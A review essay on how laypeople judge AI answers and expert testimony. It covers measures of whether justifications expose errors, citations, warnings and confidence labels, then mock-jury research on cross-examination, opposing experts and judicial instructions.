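Asking the AI for more explanation may not help much either. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or challenging its answer. People kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

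### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of how well a justification, meaning the reasoning or explanation shown with an answer, helps readers judge whether the answer is right. They call this quality error verifiability. They collect one verdict from a reader who sees only the question and the answer, and another from a reader who also sees the justification. (The two can be the same reader.) The answers then fall into four cases, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first verdict was right. The score is the average, over the four cases, of the share of verdicts that are correct when the reader sees the justification:

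v_bal = ¼ × (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Here is an invented example with 100 answers, 90 of them right:

| Case | Answers | Correct verdicts with the justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, accepted at first | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Wrong answer, rejected at first | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Right answer, rejected at first | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Right answer, accepted at first | 70 | 70 | 100% |

The score is (0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.675. After seeing the justifications, readers judged 92 of the 100 answers correctly, up from 75, but they caught only four of the ten wrong answers, down from five. All four cases count equally, so the large number of right answers doesn't mask this decline. A reader who accepts everything scores 0.5, the same as one who guesses.

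However, readers who accept too much can also raise the score by becoming more suspicious of everything, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example of a general warning, sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 0.75, but the average of the success rates on right and wrong answers rose from 0.60 to 0.645. A higher score is therefore good evidence of better checking only if readers catch more errors without rejecting many more right answers.

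Zhu and colleagues tried the procedure on 19 university students, using competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. They were correct 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each condition had only about 150 verdicts, so the difference is about four verdicts and could easily be chance. The students had also passed a mathematics test to take part, so many could probably work out the answers themselves, and the result doesn't show how justifications affect people who can't.

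Most of the evidence comes from language models acting as readers. Zhu and colleagues used three small models to judge answers from seven others, after finding that the small models' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students' (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). More accurate models tended to have lower scores. On school arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.57, while the much smaller Tulu 3.1 was right 88% of the time and scored 0.79. Of the answers wrongly accepted in the first verdict, the reader that saw the justification rejected 51% of Tulu's but only 7% of DeepSeek's. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which was right on 90% of the competition problems and still had the highest score on them, at 0.83.

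Training models on preferences between responses may account for part of this pattern. After this stage of Tulu's training, readers who saw the justification caught 60% of the arithmetic errors they had initially accepted, down from 72% before it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes the reasoning behind wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing.

The pattern could also have less worrying causes. Accurate models give few wrong answers, so their scores depend heavily on those few, which may be to questions that are hard for any reader. AI judges also tend to accept errors they would make themselves, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found in their study of correlated errors, so people might notice some of the errors that the three small models missed.

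Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style, for instance as numbered steps or with the repetition removed, did not reliably help. Nor did making the least confident answers sound unsure. Gains were typically below 0.02, and making every answer sound unsure worked at least as well. Two methods did help, and both added information that the original justification lacked:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase** compares an answer with other responses to the same question and rewrites the justification to point out likely errors and doubtful steps. It raised scores in mathematics by 0.02 to 0.08, mostly because readers caught more errors. In most cases they accepted right answers about as often as before, or more often. It did not work reliably on factual questions.
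- **Oracle-rephrase** has a stronger AI model check each claim in the justification and adds a note beside any claim that is wrong or can't be verified. It raised scores on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

The notes let a reader check a claim without knowing the facts, but the reader has to trust the fact-checker. Relying on the notes is another form of asking a second AI system, and it fails when both systems make the same mistake.

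### Citations that few people open

A link can also provide outside information, but only if the reader opens it or recognises where it leads. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones when there was no explanation. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and d′ rose by about half a point. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them.

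| When sources were available | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant opened at least one | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.57 |
| Participant opened none | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.03 |

People chose whether to open a source, so those who did may already have been more careful. They also spent about twice as long on the question. Conditions were favourable for checking, since the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but people who opened a source still accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

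Readers who don't open a citation may take its presence as a sign of quality. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Some participants unknowingly saw random citations taken from answers to other people's questions. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust.

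Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). When they checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may have removed the unearned trust, but people who were already doubtful may also have been more likely to check.

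An experiment with 4,927 people suggests that some bad citations are harder to recognise. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed people AI-generated answers on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. Reference links made people more trusting of the answers and more willing to share them. Broken, invalid or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. Ding and colleagues' random citations may have been easier to spot because their addresses often pointed to an unrelated subject, whereas an invented reference can look relevant.

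Both studies measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They show that a citation can raise trust even when no one has checked whether it supports the answer. A link to the exact clause in her lease helps a tenant check an answer only if she reads the clause.

### Warnings and highlighted passages

Aids that make people more cautious can cost them correct advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured this cost with 400 people, who answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had selected to be good or bad, and could then change their answer. Each person saw the advice in one of four forms:

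- One group saw the advice unchanged.
- A second group also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information".
- A third group saw words highlighted in pink or red where the model had given them a low probability.
- A fourth group saw the reasoning but not the final answer, which they had to work out from it.

On the logic questions, the results for people whose first answer differed from the AI's were as follows:

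| Form of the advice | Bad advice rejected | Good advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Final answer left out | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |

Highlighting made people reject 18 percentage points more of the bad advice, but also 14 points more of the good advice. Leaving out the answer also made people reject more good advice, though the increase was smaller. Neither increase in rejected good advice was statistically significant. The disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. That result needs repeating, because it comes from a single task with two questions, in a study that compared three aids on two tasks.

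No aid significantly improved that balance on the jars. If any move towards the AI's estimate counts as following it, people who had to do the last step of the calculation themselves ignored 43% of the bad advice and 33% of the good advice, compared with 15% and 9% when the advice was unchanged. They were more sceptical of all the advice but no better at judging it, with a d′ of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for unchanged advice. Some may have skipped the calculation because they already had their own estimate.

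Highlighting seems more promising than a general warning because it marks particular words, but highlighting words with a low probability can mislead readers. Bo and colleagues coloured a word strong red when the model had given it a probability below about 37%. A word may get a low probability because the fact is doubtful or because several other words would have done equally well, and a reader can't tell which from the colour.

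People may also take highlighting as a sign that the whole answer is unreliable. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted answers less when the uncertain passages were highlighted in orange than when nothing was highlighted. The drop was smaller when the confident passages were also highlighted in green, but it did not disappear.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Making people answer first should protect them from anchoring on the AI's answer, but the experiment by Bo and colleagues can't show whether it does, because every participant answered first. On the logic questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. They could have reached 62.1% by choosing the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

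"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they accept an AI's advice. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that these designs reduce overreliance on the AI but don't make people better at choosing when to rely on it. Fok and Weld add that the designs take time and effort and can leave people less satisfied.

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may also cling to their own answer. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people often kept their first answer even when the AI's advice was correct. The datasets include no comparison with people who saw the advice straight away, so it's unclear how much of this stubbornness comes from answering first. A non-expert's first answer may be little more than a guess, which is not a good reason to reject the AI's answer.

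### What the successful aids have in common

Traceable routes, visible contradictions, relevant sources and fact-checkers' notes all give readers information that tends to differ between right and wrong answers and that they can use without knowing the subject. A longer explanation or an unopened link usually doesn't provide such information. This condition for helping readers check is broader than Fok and Weld's, because readers don't always have to verify the answer themselves.

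Confidence labels, for example, can help without making anything easier to verify. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, participants saw advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five, the label was medium.

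Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels matched and by only 2 when they were reversed. People followed the labels in both cases. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they accepted its advice more often than not if it was labelled high confidence, and mostly rejected it if it was labelled low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues measured this with an index on which 1 means that people rejected correct advice as often as they accepted it. The index was 0.53 with the high label and 5.96 with the low one.

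The matching labels showed which answers were right every time, which no real system can do. Participants could not tell which labels to believe, so the benefit depended entirely on the labels' accuracy. Some of the difference may come from the puzzles, since the matching and reversed labels appeared on different puzzles.

General warnings seem to help people even though they don't indicate which answers are wrong. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, every answer carried the same disclaimer, yet people seemed to judge the logic questions better with it. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 419 people, likewise found that a warning about possible inaccuracies helped people detect false content. The warning did not significantly lower how truthful they thought the genuine content was, although the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust.

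One explanation is that a warning prompts people to use knowledge they already have. Anyone who reads a logic question closely has a chance of finding the flaw in the advice, and many people know enough to doubt a claim that is badly wrong. A tenant who has never read the rules on deposits has much less knowledge to use, so a warning may only make her doubt right and wrong answers alike. The effect of a warning may also fade, because people learn to ignore a message that appears every time, as Bo and colleagues note. Their participants saw the disclaimer only four times.

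## Cross-examination and what it does to lay judgement

A user who reads the warning "AI can make mistakes" still has to find the mistakes alone. Jurors get help judging expert witnesses, because the opposing lawyer questions the expert in front of them and tries to expose mistakes. Chatbot users can ask follow-up questions too, but they seldom know which ones would expose an error. Psychologists have tested how cross-examination affects mock jurors, research participants who hear or read a simulated trial and give a verdict.

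### How it works and why courts rely on it

In an American trial, the side that calls an expert witness questions them first, in direct examination, where the expert presents their qualifications, methods and conclusion. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the expert and may ask leading questions, which suggest their own answer ("You had no control group, did you?"). These questions can be about the person, such as their degrees, their fee and how often they testify for the same side, or about the quality of the work. The first lawyer can then question the expert again, in redirect examination, to try to repair any damage to their testimony.

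A cross-examining lawyer wants to win, and so attacks a sound expert as readily as an unsound one. Cross-examination can therefore help jurors only if it damages bad evidence more than good evidence. Otherwise it makes them more sceptical of expert evidence in general.

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", a line that US Supreme Court justices have repeated in their opinions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the Court told federal judges to admit scientific evidence only if it is relevant and reliable. It named vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof as safeguards for evidence that is "shaky but admissible".

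Wise, Sartori and colleagues (2014), in *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, give three conditions that cross-examination has to meet. They were writing about eyewitnesses, but the conditions apply to experts as well:

1. The lawyer knows enough to see the flaw and bring it out.
2. The jurors know enough to understand why it matters.
3. The jurors can apply it to the case they are deciding.

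Lawyers often miss flaws in an expert's research. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) describes an experiment in which employment lawyers read about an expert's study that was sound in some versions and flawed in others. They rated its scientific quality about the same either way. Of the lawyers, 95% would have asked the judge to exclude the study, mostly as a matter of routine. Only 5% of these objected to the validity of the research, and half of those who did named the actual flaw.

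Austin then had 95 lawyers assess an intelligence test and write questions for the psychologist who had used it. When the test was unreliable, they gave it lower ratings but did not write questions that would expose the problem. When the psychologist had expected a particular result before giving the test, their ratings did not fall, although some wrote questions about that expectation.

*Litigation-Generated Science* (2007) argues that lawyers briefed by their own experts can expose poor research, and may do so better than peer review. Most mock trials assume the lawyer has been briefed in this way, because the researchers write the lawyer's questions, and test only how jurors respond to those questions.

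### Two experts of unequal quality

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, recorded a mock trial about a man who blamed his colon cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, at his workplace. An expert for the man described a study in which PCBs caused cancer in rats, and an expert for the company described a study that found no link. One study was much stronger, with a control group, a realistic way of dosing the rats and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The weak study had none of these. Half the participants heard the man's expert present the strong study, and the other half heard the company's expert present it. The two experts had similar credentials, fees and records of testifying, so participants could not use these to tell which one had the better evidence.

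The participants were 192 students in 32 juries of six. Each jury had three people who enjoy thinking hard, according to a questionnaire, and three who don't. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition. All the juries heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for one side. Sixteen juries also heard a lawyer ask the weak expert about the missing control group, the unrealistic doses and the lack of peer review.

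Before deliberating, participants each gave a verdict and their confidence in it. They then had half an hour to reach a unanimous verdict as a jury, and afterwards gave their own verdicts again. Salerno and colleagues called a verdict accurate if it agreed with the strong study. They combined verdict and confidence into a score from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one). Participants also rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6.

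| Questions to the weak expert | Stage | Verdict accuracy (1–22) | Credibility of strong expert | Credibility of weak expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials only | Before deliberation | 15.27 | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
| Credentials only | After deliberation | 16.52 | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |
| Credentials and research | Before deliberation | 16.28 | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| Credentials and research | After deliberation | 17.51 | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |

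Before deliberation, participants in both groups rated the two experts almost equally credible. The ratings diverged during deliberation, and they diverged much more in juries that had heard about the flaws in the research. In those juries, the strong expert gained credibility while the weak one lost it, so the questions had not made people distrust experts in general.

The results for verdicts are less clear. Salerno and colleagues report that deliberation improved accuracy only in juries that had heard the questions about research. In their statistical model, people low in need for cognition became slightly less accurate in the other juries, though this result fell just short of significance. Yet the raw averages rose by about 1.2 points in both groups.

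Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. The other 19 agreed on the wrong one or ran out of time.

In transcripts of the juries' discussions, 80% of the 1,642 comments about the experts concerned the substance of their testimony. One juror, for example, pointed out that an expert had no control group and had given the rats larger doses than the workers received. Another 14% of the comments concerned matters such as credentials, fees and manner of speaking.

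Juries that spent more of their discussion on credentials and the like were more likely to reach the accurate verdict, though with only 32 juries the evidence for this is weak. In the juries that had heard about the flawed research, the benefit came from members who already favoured the accurate verdict. The more they used such arguments alongside the science, the more persuasive their fellow jurors found them. Members who favoured the inaccurate verdict became less persuasive when they did the same. Since the experts' credentials were equal by design, this talk could not reveal who was right. It seems to have helped jurors who had already worked that out persuade the rest. Jurors chose for themselves whether to argue this way, so the more persuasive ones may have differed in other respects.

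A larger limitation is that only the weak expert faced questions about research, so jurors could have reached the accurate verdict by distrusting whichever expert the lawyer attacked harder. Every study has flaws, and in a real trial a capable lawyer would also look for them in the strong study.

### Varying the science and the questions

An experiment has to vary the quality of the evidence and the kind of questioning independently to separate sensitivity from scepticism. If informed questions improve sensitivity, the gap between ratings of sound and flawed research widens, but if they only increase scepticism, both ratings fall.

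In a study by Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999), which Austin recounts, students heard a psychologist testify about sexual harassment, based on research that was either valid or invalid. The lawyer asked about either the research methods or the psychologist's qualifications. Questions about methods did not help the students judge the research, and the students relied on mental shortcuts instead.

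Austin and Kovera (2015) tested a longer cross-examination of an expert on eyewitness memory whose study either had or lacked a control group. Students who heard an attack on the expert's credentials gave both studies high ratings. Those who heard detailed questions about the science rated the sound study as more valid than the flawed one, which is consistent with the questions making them more sensitive to the quality of the study.

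Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises a less encouraging jury experiment from Austin's dissertation, which she later published with Kovera under the name Chorn. The 192 mock jurors heard about an intelligence test that was sound, had low reliability, or was given by a psychologist who knew what result to expect. In the informed cross-examination, the psychologist admitted that her expectations could have made the test invalid. Even so, the questions did not help jurors judge the test's validity or reliability.

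A personal attack on an expert can damage her credibility even when it has no basis. In an experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) that Austin describes, a lawyer asked an expert a question that cast doubt on her credibility. Participants rated her as less credible whether she admitted the charge, denied it or never answered because the lawyer withdrew the question. Because the drop doesn't depend on the answer, it can't help jurors tell good experts from bad ones.

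### Bite marks and bullets

Forensic examiners often decide by eye whether two marks match, and a cross-examiner can question that judgement. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, tested how such questioning affected jurors at a county courthouse. The key prosecution witness in their hypothetical case was a forensic dentist. Jurors found him less credible, and were less likely to convict, when he admitted under questioning that his interpretation rested on subjective judgement.

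That result can't distinguish sensitivity from scepticism, because the questions changed while the evidence stayed the same. Jurors may have understood the problem with subjective judgement, or they may have rated the witness lower simply because the witness was under attack.

In a more informative part of the experiment, some jurors learned that the dentist had seen information about the case that was irrelevant to his task and could have biased him. Others learned that his laboratory had kept it from him. Jurors gave more weight to the dentist who had not seen it, so they responded to a real difference in procedure. The experiment did not vary whether the bite mark matched, so it can't show whether jurors became better at spotting false matches.

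*Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) reports two experiments with about 200 people for each version of a case. In that case, as described in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025), a masked man fires into the floor of a shop during an attempted robbery. Two days later, police find a handgun during a traffic stop, and an examiner compares the bullet from the shop with bullets from that gun.

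In the first experiment, 21% of participants convicted when the examiner called the comparison inconclusive and 61% when he said he had identified the gun. More cautious ways of declaring a match made little difference, except that the conviction rate fell to 39% when he said the gun "cannot be excluded".

The second experiment added a cross-examination. The examiner conceded that his field has no formal rules for what counts as a match, claimed he had never made an error, and did not know of a government report that had questioned his methods. None of this noticeably changed the verdicts or people's views of the evidence. The experiment varied the examiner's conclusion but not the quality of his work, so it can't show whether people are sensitive to poor work. It could have detected general scepticism but did not.

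Pompedda and colleagues gave the same case to the language model GPT-4o, which responded very differently. It returned 521 guilty verdicts in 2,800 runs without cross-examination and four in 2,800 with it. They see this as a sign that such models may evaluate forensic evidence better than jurors do. But the quality of the examiner's work was the same throughout, so the drop could equally reflect extreme scepticism.

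In some studies of firearms evidence, cross-examination made people less certain. In *Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence*, a study of 114 potential jurors, Cooper, Scanlon and Shooter (2025) found that a cross-examination citing criticism of the field made participants less certain of an examiner's statements, and that a redirect examination did not undo the effect. The study did not compare good forensic work with bad.

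In *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020) told participants how well a forensic examiner had done on blind proficiency tests, which examiners take without knowing they are being tested. In an experiment with 1,420 people, cross-examination significantly reduced guilty votes and ratings of the examiner when the examiner's proficiency was low. If verdicts held steady for highly proficient examiners, cross-examination made participants more sensitive to proficiency. Novices can use proficiency results as a track record without understanding how examiners compare bullets.

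### Why the results differ

Whether cross-examination helps depends a good deal on the type of flaw. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) gave each mock juror a study that was either valid or had one of three flaws: a missing control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or room for the experimenter's expectations to influence the result. Only the missing control group lowered jurors' ratings of the study's quality. Austin and Kovera's successful cross-examination also concerned a missing control group, so it may have strengthened an ability that jurors already had. The cross-examinations that failed concerned harder ideas, such as a test's reliability or whether a study measures what it is meant to measure.

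But Thompson and Scurich's courthouse jurors did grasp the danger of an expert's expectations, unlike the jurors in Chorn and Kovera's experiment. This may be because the courthouse jurors also heard the lawyers argue about the bias, and so learned why it mattered. The firearms case had no closing arguments. A cross-examiner usually gets the admission first and explains its importance in the closing argument, so an experiment without closing arguments may miss much of the effect of cross-examination.

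Salerno and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments failed to find an effect because participants did not deliberate. Their credibility ratings support this, since the questions about research made little difference until the juries had deliberated. Deliberation doesn't seem essential, though, because Crozier and colleagues found an effect among people recruited online to read a transcript.

Better questions may also help, since Austin and Kovera succeeded with a more extensive cross-examination than the one in the 1999 experiment. However, jurors drew no conclusion from the psychologist's admission that her test could be invalid, and it is hard to imagine a more helpful answer. Good questions meet the first of the three conditions, but jurors must still understand what the answers mean. In practice, the questions are probably worse than those in experiments. Salerno and colleagues note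 that lawyers are often told not to challenge an expert's science unless they know it as well as the expert does.

Cross-examination may also work better on eyewitnesses than on experts. In a 1979 experiment by Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson, which Austin describes, leading questions made mock jurors believe accurate eyewitnesses more and inaccurate ones less. A mistaken eyewitness may falter under pressure in ways anyone can notice, but an expert can answer every question fluently even if their study is flawed.

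### What mock trials cannot show

Most of these experiments used students or online participants, who read or heard a shortened case and whose verdicts had no real consequences. Results from such settings don't always hold up in more realistic ones. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), people in an online experiment were influenced by whether a forensic method had been scientifically tested, but people in a realistic jury simulation were not. The examiner's background and experience had a strong effect in both. Individual verdicts are also an uncertain guide to jury verdicts, since *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions for Child Sexual Assault* (2021) reports systematic differences between the decisions of individual jurors and those of juries after deliberation.

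The experiments also do not measure how often cross-examination leads to a true verdict. Salerno and colleagues count a verdict as accurate if it follows the better study, but good and poor studies alike can reach right or wrong conclusions. Real trials rarely have a known correct verdict to compare with the jury's.

Mock trials also begin with the expert already in the witness box, so comparing two versions of the questioning can't show whether cross-examination improves expert evidence before anyone testifies. The prospect of hostile questions may make experts more careful or persuade a lawyer not to call a weak one. This effect has no obvious equivalent for evidence from a machine, which no lawyer can question.

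## Opposing experts, neutral experts and instructions from the judge

Cross-examination relies on a lawyer to expose a bad expert, and many lawyers don't know enough science to do it. Courts have other ways to help jurors. The other side can answer with its own expert, and the judge can advise jurors on what to look for. Less often, the judge appoints an expert neither side hired, or questions both sides' experts together.

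| Form of help | Who chooses | What the jury hears | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing expert | The other side | A second opinion, or criticism of the first expert's work | Jurors may end up doubting both experts |
| Judge's instructions | The judge, often from a standard text | Advice on what makes evidence reliable | Jurors may discount good and bad evidence equally |
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, often after asking both sides for names | An opinion from someone neither side hired, though the judge may not tell them so | Jurors may defer to an expert who is wrong |
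| Experts questioned together | Each side chooses its own | Usually nothing, because most of these hearings have no jury | The more forceful expert may dominate |

### Doubting one expert or both

Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert helps mock jurors recognise a flawed study. In their written trial, a defence expert presented research that was sound in some versions and flawed in others. Some participants read only this testimony. Others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either addressed the methods behind the defence expert's research or gave a more standard reply.

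Participants convicted more often whenever the prosecution called an expert, regardless of whether the research was sound or whether the prosecution's expert discussed its methods. This second expert therefore hurt defendants with good scientific evidence as well as those with bad evidence. If the second expert had made jurors better at judging the research, the flawed study would have lost more influence than the sound one.

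Kovera explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that the opposing testimony led jurors to question whether other scientists accepted the research, and so to doubt both experts. Disagreement between experts is a fair reason to think a question is unsettled, but it doesn't show which expert is right.

Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, reports the same scepticism of all experts from three further studies, which included a sexual harassment case and a murder trial. Levett also tried several ways to improve the safeguard, with uncertain results. Jones and Kovera (2015) had more success when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the study's flaws and show how they undermined its conclusions. The demonstration let jurors follow each step themselves.

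### When the first expert was right

An opposing expert can strongly affect verdicts. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 jury-eligible adults a mock robbery trial. In most versions, a fingerprint expert testified for the prosecution, and in some of these the defence called its own expert. One explained that fingerprint comparison is subjective and can go wrong. Another had examined the print and found it too poor to compare, and a third concluded that the defendant could not have left it.

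The table shows the verdicts alongside participants' average estimates of the chance that the defendant committed the robbery. The figures come from *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics.

| Evidence | Voted to convict | Estimate by jurors who think false convictions are worse | Estimate by jurors who think false acquittals are worse |
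|---|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% | 49% | 47% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% | 73% | 81% |
| Defence expert: the method can go wrong | 58% | 60% | 73% |
| Defence expert: the print is too poor | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Defence expert: the defendant did not leave it | 32% | 48% | 52% |

Mitchell told CSAFE that the two defence experts who had examined the print "completely neutralized" the prosecution's evidence. That slightly overstates the effect on verdicts, because the prosecution's expert raised the conviction rate by 52 points and the most effective defence expert lowered it by 44.

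The experiment can't show whether this was an improvement, because it never varied whether the prosecution's expert was right. If he was right, a jury that believed the defence expert would reject good evidence and might free a robber.

According to an article in Criminal Legal News, fingerprint examiners wrongly declare a match in up to 1 in 306 or up to 1 in 18 comparisons between prints from different people, depending on the study. At the higher rate, if half of all comparisons involve prints from the same person and examiners recognise every one of these, 18 out of 19 declared matches are correct. A defence expert who discredited every declared match would then discredit 18 correct matches for every wrong one.

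Jurors may not have given the print too much weight to begin with. The prosecution's expert raised their average estimate of guilt from just under 50% to between 73% and 81%, which multiplies the odds by roughly three to five. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 18, a declared match can multiply the odds that the print is the defendant's by as much as 18. Jurors may have raised the odds of guilt by less because people can leave fingerprints for innocent reasons.

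A defence expert improves verdicts only if one is more likely to testify when the first expert is wrong. The way lawyers choose experts weakens this link. Suppose that an honest examiner would call a print too poor to compare in 80% of cases where the original match was wrong and in 10% of cases where it was right. If the defence consults one examiner, this opinion is eight times as likely when the match was wrong. But if the defence can consult seven examiners who judge independently, and call any one of them who gives the opinion it wants, its chance of finding one is

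1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%

when the match was right, and almost 100% when it was wrong. The opinion is now only about twice as likely when the match was wrong, yet the jury hears exactly the same testimony. Many defendants, of course, can't afford even one expert.

An opposing expert may also reduce trust in a whole field, not just in the disputed evidence. Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024), in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, found that defence experts reduced guilty verdicts and made people think firearms examination was less reliable in general. That could be useful if people trust the field too much, but it doesn't help them recognise which examiner has made a mistake.

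Jurors also disagree about which mistakes are worse. Mitchell and Garrett's *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions* (2019) found that the largest group of Americans think a false acquittal and a false conviction are equally bad, while a sizeable minority think a false acquittal is worse. In the fingerprint trial, jurors who worried more about false acquittals were less willing to believe a defence expert unless that expert ruled the defendant out. The same rebuttal may therefore persuade one jury but not another, for reasons unrelated to the print.

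### The New Jersey eyewitness instruction

Instructions from the judge avoid the problem of partisan experts. In July 2012, New Jersey's courts introduced a detailed instruction on eyewitnesses, based on decades of research on memory. The judge tells jurors that memory is not like a video recording, that a witness's confidence may not show whether the witness is right, and that stress, distance and poor light can cause mistakes. The judge also explains how the police can influence a witness's choice of suspect.

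Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested whether this instruction helps jurors tell strong identifications from weak ones. They recruited 335 people online to watch a video, about 35 minutes long, of a murder trial. The defendant was accused of robbing and killing a petrol station cashier, and the case depended on a witness who had picked him out from a set of photographs.

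The researchers edited the video to make the identification strong or weak. In the strong version, the witness saw eight photographs. The police officer showing them did not know which man was the suspect and warned that the culprit might not be among them. In the weak version, the witness saw five photographs, and the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no such warning, asked leading questions, and gave encouraging feedback after the witness chose.

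At the end, the judge read out either the New Jersey instruction or a shorter one modelled on Florida's. The Florida text lists questions for jurors to consider, such as whether the witness seemed to have an accurate memory, but does not explain how memory or police procedure can mislead. The New Jersey text gives jurors some clear tests, such as whether a set of photographs contained at least six. Anyone who applied these tests would discount the weak identification but not the strong one.

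With the new instruction, jurors discounted both weak and strong identifications, and the conviction rate fell by 14 percentage points in each version of the case. After adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics, the odds of conviction were 2.55 times as high with the standard instruction as with the new one (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 4.89). The table also includes two earlier experiments that Papailiou and colleagues describe. In the table, an acquittal counts as rejecting the identification, so d′ measures how well jurors separated weak identifications from strong ones, not innocent defendants from guilty ones.

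| Experiment | Guidance | Convicted on weak identification | Convicted on strong identification | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues | Standard instruction | 23% | 26% | 0.10 |
| Papailiou and colleagues | New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% | 0.17 |
| Greene | No special instruction | 3% | 41% | 1.65 |
| Greene | *Telfaire* instruction | 3% | 7% | 0.40 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues | Standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% | about 0 |
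| Pawlenko and colleagues | Slides on eyewitness evidence | 16% | 55% | 1.12 |

This is the clearest case of general scepticism in the research on juries. Sensitivity stayed close to zero under both instructions, while the criterion c fell from −0.69 to −1.26, meaning that jurors became much more willing to reject any identification. Jurors still said they understood the judge under both instructions, and their confidence in their verdicts was about the same.

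However, the experiment can't rule out a modest improvement in sensitivity. Each version of the trial had only 80 to 88 participants, and few of those who heard the new instruction convicted. A 95% interval calculated from the published standard error runs from roughly a threefold change in odds in one direction to a fourfold change in the other. Jurors also hardly distinguished between the two identifications under the standard instruction, so the new instruction had little existing skill to build on.

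Greene found a worse result for the *Telfaire* instruction, an older warning that American courts have used since the 1970s. It cut the conviction rate from 41% to 7% when the identification was strong, and left it at 3% when the identification was weak. Jurors distinguished strong identifications from weak ones quite well without the instruction, but mostly failed to do so with it.

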